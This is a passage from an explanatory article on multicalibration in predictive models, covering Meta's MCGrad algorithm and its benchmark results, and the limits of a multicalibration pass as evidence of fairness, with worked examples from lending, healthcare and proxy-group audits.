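Tax and colleagues built MCGrad so that users would not have to list groups or search at length for good settings. Users name only the columns that matter, such as age and country. In each round, a standard program fits a series of small decision trees to correct the current predictions. The trees can also use those predictions as a column, so a tree can single out, say, young users with predictions above 0.8. The algorithm then rescales the predictions slightly and starts the next round. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't lower that loss, the original model stays unchanged.

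They tested it on 11 public data sets of 11,000 to 3.2 million people, starting each time from a logistic regression. The baselines were isotonic regression, the 2018 algorithm, and the tree method by Jin and colleagues. The table gives the average reduction in the Kuiper-based score, here in units of noise. "Generated groups" are a large collection of automatically formed column combinations. "Listed groups" are the fewer than 15 groups per data set that the 2018 algorithm and Jin and colleagues' method were given in advance.

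| | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| 2018 algorithm | 1% | 36% |

MCGrad's clear advantage is therefore on groups that nobody listed. For listed groups, its error was the lowest on only five of the 11 data sets. Each of the other methods increased the error for generated groups on three or four data sets, while MCGrad did so on none. Stopping after one round instead of repeating the correction more than doubled the error on six data sets.

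These gains seem to conflict with Hansen and colleagues' finding that logistic regression needs little correction, probably because the measurements differ. A score in units of noise grows with the size of the data set, so with millions of people it registers errors too small to matter much in a comparison of ECE. The generated groups also include many more subsets where errors could go unnoticed. And decision trees can represent patterns that a logistic regression can't, so part of the improvement comes from adding a better model. MCGrad reduced the logarithmic loss by 10 percent on average, whereas the theorem guarantees only that correction does little harm.

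Speed matters for a company that makes over a million corrected predictions per second. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while Jin and colleagues' method took about 1,300 and the 2018 algorithm about 5,000.

Meta developed MCGrad and tested it on its own products, and outsiders can't check the results. On one platform, the team ran live comparisons for 27 models that already used Platt scaling. In 24 cases, the version with MCGrad did significantly better and replaced the old one. On another platform, the team evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad. The logarithmic loss improved for 89 percent of them and the ECE for 86 percent, with a median reduction in ECE of 54 percent. These measures cover the whole population, so they don't show how much the errors within groups changed.

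A minority of models got worse despite the early stopping. For each change listed below, a tenth of the models did as badly or worse. Precision–recall area measures how well a model picks out the cases with label 1, and higher is better.

| | 120 models, first period | 65 models, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Precision–recall area | −2.1% | −4.9% |
| ECE | +7.6% | +26.2% |

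Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these cases and traced most to mistakes by the models' developers, such as using training and test data that clearly came from different populations. No correction can be expected to work when the populations differ like this, since the gaps it estimates in one may not exist in the other. Early stopping doesn't help either if the held-out data come from the training population rather than the test population.

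## What a pass shows about fairness

A predictor can discriminate because its training data already favor some people over others. It can also discriminate because the learning algorithm, through malice or neglect, adds a bias that the data don't support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues offer multicalibration as protection only against bias that the algorithm adds. The argument that a multicalibrated predictor adds none rests on three premises:

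1. The true probabilities p* are the right standard, so a predictor that matched them exactly would add no discrimination.
2. C contains every group that matters, so a predictor can't stray from p* on such a group without failing.
3. A remaining gap of up to α does equally little harm in every group.

### When following the true probabilities seems fair

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues support the first premise with the example of a genomics company that predicts people's risk of genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, where it is rare. Lowering the predictions for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's would misinform them about their health, and so would giving them all the same high prediction. Multicalibration requires the company to look for differences within each group, even if Ashkenazi customers then get more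 false alarms. The label here is the disease itself, and past injustice doesn't affect who inherits it.

In their harder example, about mortgages, most people in a certain community are poor and unlikely to repay a loan. The lender's algorithm concentrates on more profitable customers and gives everyone there the same low probability, so the community's qualified members can't get mortgages. Multicalibration rules this out if the qualified members form a group in C. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues admit that multicalibration may not be enough, because the community may have received too few loans in the past for anyone to learn how its members differ, or the data may contain too little information about them.

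The bank example shows how limited data can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the bank records nothing about borrowers from B except their community. All 400 then have p* = 0.4 by definition, and a prediction of 0.4 passes for every group that the data can define. If the bank lends only when the prediction is above 0.5, it rejects all 400, including the 200 urban borrowers, of whom 120 would repay.

If salaries in the community are low because of past discrimination, a lender who follows the true probabilities of repayment carries that discrimination into new decisions, even when the data are perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases. They call unfair data the most important aspect of fairness that multicalibration does not address. A pass is therefore evidence that the bank's algorithm learned faithfully from the data, a much weaker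 claim than that the bank lends fairly.

*From the Real Towards the Ideal* (Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum, 2023) points out that a person's chance of success depends on the environment as well as the person. A talented journalist has worse prospects in a newsroom that treats women badly than in one that supports them. If an employer accurately predicts that she is unlikely to succeed there, the reason may be its own treatment of women.

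### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can also differ from what the decision is supposed to be about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the standard example. It studied a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra-care programs. The programs are for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm, which doesn't use race, predicts the cost of each patient's care.

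The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. As a prediction of cost, the score was well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

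Adding groups to C can't reveal this bias, because the true expected costs pass for every C. An auditor has to compare the same scores with patients' health instead of their costs. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new predictors on different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the label was costs and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5 percent.

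The natural reply to this objection is therefore to use a better label, but one isn't always available. Health has no single measure, and a bank can't observe how its borrowers would have repaid if their community had never suffered discrimination.

### Correcting the standard

One could instead keep the recorded labels and aim to predict corrected probabilities, which describe what would happen in a fairer world. Dwork and colleagues ask which corrections a learner can make when all its labels come from the real world. Suppose half of a large group repay their loans, and the correction adds 0.2 to each person's true probability of repaying, up to a maximum of 1. If everyone has a true probability of 0.5, the corrected average is 0.7. If a random half have a probability of 1 and the others 0, only those at 0 can gain, and the corrected average is 0.6. The labels look the same in both cases,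 so no learner can determine which average is correct.

They prove that this is the only obstacle. A learner can produce a predictor that is multicalibrated to the corrected probabilities if, and only if, the correction has the same expected result in both kinds of world. (The impossibility half assumes that the sample almost never contains two people with identical data.)

A correction that equalizes the average of two groups meets this condition. For the bank, the real averages are 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The correction leaves A alone and replaces each probability p* in B with t + (1 − t)p*, where

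t = (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 1/3.

| | A | B, real | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Rural | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Rural borrowers from B now score higher than rural borrowers from A, although they repay half as often. This ranking may be right if discrimination caused the whole difference between the communities, and wrong if it caused only part of it. The theorem shows that the bank could learn these predictions, but not whether it should use them.

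Data on repayments can sometimes rule out an account of how the bias arose. *How to be fair?* (2024) assumes something about the fair world, such as equal rates of good outcomes in all groups, and models how bias altered the labels. It then derives a condition that the recorded data must satisfy. One of its example data sets satisfies the condition, while another probably came from a process other than the one assumed. But passing this test shows only that the account is possible, and a predictor that is accurate for one assumed fair world can be inaccurate for another. In simulations of college admissions in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), none of the correction methods removed all the effects of past injustice when it had affected the applicants' features.

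### Which groups to include

How much a pass shows about fairness depends on the collection of groups C. Hansen and colleagues observe that theoretical papers often use enormous or even infinite collections of groups, while practitioners tend to care about a short list based on race, sex and ethnicity.

The mortgage example is a reason to use a large class. The qualified members of a poor community may have nothing in common except a steady record of paying rent, and no list of protected groups would include them. Suppose the bank predicts 0.8 for A's urban borrowers, 0.4 for its rural borrowers, and 0.4 for everyone in B. This predictor is exactly multicalibrated on A and B. It fails once C also contains the urban group, because urban borrowers with a prediction of 0.4 repay at a rate of 0.6. Checking the urban group, which isn't defined by community, reveals that the bank made distinctions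 in A that it didn't make in B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that a general class avoids singling out groups by sensitive attributes for special treatment, which is illegal in some contexts.

The case for a short list is that some groups matter more than others. A class such as "all combinations of four attributes" reflects what a computer can search, and it can omit a group that matters because the data don't record that group. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* proposes a principle that gives disadvantaged groups priority. Under this principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for them without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. The predictor that gives everyone in B the same 0.4 violates the principle if B is disadvantaged, since the bank could improve its predictions for B without making those for A worse. A bank that passes for every C because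 it has collected so little data on B arguably violates it too. C can contain both the listed groups and a general class.

Both approaches also need a minimum group size, γ, because small groups provide too few labels. This limit can exclude the people a fairness audit is meant to protect. *Proportional Multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2022) uses emergency department records in which American Indian and Alaska Native patients account for 427 of 173,561 visits, or 0.25 percent. The records distinguish 14 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity, but only five are large enough when γ = 0.05, the lower of the two values in the paper's experiments. Patients in the other nine still belong to bigger groups, such as all women, but errors on them can cancel out against errors on other patients in those groups.

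### When group membership is missing

Many organizations don't know their customers' or patients' race, for legal reasons or because nobody asked. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) shows how to put an upper limit on the possible violation anyway. The auditor has people's data and labels but not their groups. A second party has data that includes group membership and uses it to build a proxy, a rule that guesses membership from x. The auditor also needs the proxy's error rate, err, the share of the population it misclassifies. Both data sets must come from the same population, but the method makes no assumption about which people the proxy misclassifies.

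For both multiaccuracy and multicalibration, they prove that

violation on the true group ≤ violation on the proxy group + min(err, √(MSE · err)),

where MSE is the average squared difference between prediction and label. The violation here is a summed error that counts each gap by its share of the whole population. Replacing the true group with the proxy changes this sum only through the misclassified people, and each of them can contribute at most their own share. That gives the term err. The square root is smaller only when the model predicts labels better than the proxy predicts membership.

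They tested the method by hiding attributes they actually had. Two tasks used 2018 California census data, and the third used 127,118 chest X-rays. The table gives the results for decision trees before and after correcting the predictor on the proxy groups.

| Task | Hidden | Largest reported proxy error | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.122 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
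| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.079 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.092 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The true violations were within the bounds in all three tasks. For two better X-ray models, a logistic regression and a neural network, the bounds were already 0.11 and 0.12 before correction, which hardly changed them. Most of what remains in the last column is proxy error, which changing the predictor cannot remove.

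The bounds measure error relative to the whole population, so they barely limit the error in small groups. A bound of 0.13 permits any error in a group that makes up 10 percent of the population. A low proxy error doesn't help much either, because for a group of 2 percent, a proxy that never assigns anyone to the group has an error of only 0.02.

Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that using proxies to guess sensitive attributes such as race can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and they recommend using proxies only to assess and improve fairness. They also note that models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly, whether or not anyone checks. In the insurance data, for example, a column recording whether someone gave birth in the past year helps reveal their sex.

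### The same tolerance at different base rates

An error of 0.05 is half of a true rate of 10 percent but only a tenth of a true rate of 50 percent. A tolerance relative to the size of a category doesn't address this, because it still allows the same gap in probability at every base rate.

Suppose patients from two groups all receive a predicted 10 percent chance of needing a hospital bed. With α = 0.05, the true rates can be 5 percent in one group and 15 percent in the other, a ratio of 3. With a prediction of 50 percent, the true rates can be 45 and 55 percent, a ratio of only about 1.2. La Cava and colleagues worry that doctors will learn to distrust the score for certain groups and then treat patients with the same score differently.

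Their reply is proportional multicalibration. For every group in C and every predicted value v, with the same exemption for a share α of the group, it requires

|average true probability − v| ≤ α · average true probability.

With α = 0.05 and v = 0.1, the true rate must be between 0.095 and 0.105. For any v, the true rates of two groups with the same prediction differ by a factor of at most 1.05/0.95, or about 1.11. The condition also implies ordinary multicalibration with the same α, because the average true probability is at most 1.

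They tested it on the emergency department records, predicting whether the hospital would admit a patient. Admission rates ranged from 10 percent for Hispanic women to 48 percent for American Indian and Alaska Native men, and were higher still for patients of unknown race. They corrected a logistic regression and a random forest, once with the ordinary multicalibration algorithm and once with a version that uses the proportional tolerance. The table gives the largest errors in any category, using the settings that did best on each measure.

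| Model and correction | Largest gap | Largest gap as a share of the admission rate | Corrections needed for the proportional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.116 | 0.334 | 376 |
| Logistic regression, proportional | 0.108 | 0.287 | 52 |
| Random forest, ordinary | 0.147 | 0.356 | 504 |
| Random forest, proportional | 0.135 | 0.325 | 188 |

The proportional version did better on both measures and barely affected the models' ability to rank patients. But an ordinary correction with a small enough α came fairly close, though it needed many more steps. Even in the best result, one category's error was 29 percent of its admission rate, although part of that is probably sampling noise.

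The condition also takes more data to check. At a true rate of 10 percent, α = 0.05 allows a gap of only 0.005. Estimating the rate in a single category to within 0.005 with 95 percent confidence takes about 13,800 labels, compared with 138 to estimate it within 0.05. The algorithm therefore skips categories whose outcome rate is below a chosen minimum. These are the categories where a fixed tolerance is largest relative to the rate.

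Proportional error also depends on which outcome gets the label 1. If a bank predicts a 95 percent chance of repayment and the true rate is 90 percent, the error is about 6 percent of the repayment rate. If the bank instead predicts a 5 percent chance of default, the same error is 50 percent of the true default rate of 10 percent. Ordinary multicalibration treats both versions alike, and it may fit some uses better. If a hospital plans its beds with predictions that are off by 0.05, it will be wrong by 50 beds per 1,000 patients, whatever the base rate. Proportional error matters more when people compare scores across groups or when the predicted event is rare and serious.

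The published version, *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2023), appeared at a conference on health and machine learning. Hansen and colleagues list it among applied studies that did not test their methods on a variety of data sets. Their own large comparison measured ordinary calibration error. In 2025, Guy and colleagues showed how to adapt their running-total score by dividing each person's error by the prediction, so that an error of 0.05 counts as 0.5 at a prediction of 0.1 and as 0.1 at a prediction of 0.5. They also suggested another method for data where the label 1 is rare. Proportional multicalibration is therefore an available variant, but it hasn't replaced the original condition.

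### The conflict with equal error rates

Many people would call a predictor unfair if its mistakes fall more heavily on one group, even if it is multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer with an example in which a forecaster, a year in advance, gives city A an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten winter days and city B a 20 percent chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts were as good as anyone could hope for, but the predicted chance of rain was 80 percent on A's two dry days and only 20 percent on B's eight. The mayor of A complains that the forecaster hurt tourism, since A's sunny days were just as sunny as B's.

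The mayor is asking for what Kleinberg and colleagues call balance, which means that both cities should have the same average forecast among days that turn out dry, and likewise among days that turn out rainy. If a city's days can't be told apart in advance, the average forecast for its dry days can't reliably differ from the average for all its days. Balance then requires the same average forecast for both cities. A forecast of 50 percent everywhere would satisfy the mayor, but it would be wrong by 30 percentage points in each city. Unequal errors can therefore arise without discrimination, because the base rates differ and the outcomes are uncertain.

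Breast cancer screening is a similar case. Older women have a higher risk, so a model with accurate predictions will usually give more false alarms among them. Bharti and colleagues warn that equalizing the false alarm rates across ages could mean missing more cancers in older women.

The case for equal error rates is stronger when the predictions are about people, who can be wronged, than when they are about the weather. Suppose the bank knows the true probability of repayment in every cell and lends only when it is above 0.7. The bank accepts A's urban borrowers and rejects everyone else. It rejects 80 of the 240 borrowers in A who would repay, and all 160 in B. Each of those 160 people is denied a loan because of the repayment record of others who look similar in the bank's data. Unequal error rates can also mean that the bank has worse data on one group. A pass can't reveal this, because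 p* depends on the data the bank has.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept part of this. They recognize that defenders of balance can say it conflicts with the true probabilities, p*, "yes, and purposely so!", because those probabilities may reflect past injustice. They reply that this is a form of corrective discrimination, which some situations call for and others, like the Tay-Sachs example, do not.

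However, it may be impossible to build the correction into the predictions. Dwork and colleagues consider one group in which everyone has a true probability of 0.8 and another in which everyone has 0.2. Balance among people with label 1 would raise the second group to 0.8. But the same labels could also arise if each person's probability were already 0 or 1. Everyone with label 1 would then have a probability of 1 in both groups, and no correction would be needed. No learner can tell from the labels which case holds, so none can guarantee even multiaccuracy for the corrected probabilities.

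Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead suggest making the predictor multicalibrated first, then applying the corrective measure to it. The bank could keep its accurate predictions and lower the cutoff for B to 0.55, if the law allows different cutoffs. It would then lend to B's 200 urban borrowers and turn away 40 of the 160 people in B who would repay, or 25 percent, compared with 33 percent in A. From the predictions, the bank could also estimate that the change would bring 120 more repaid loans and 80 more defaults.
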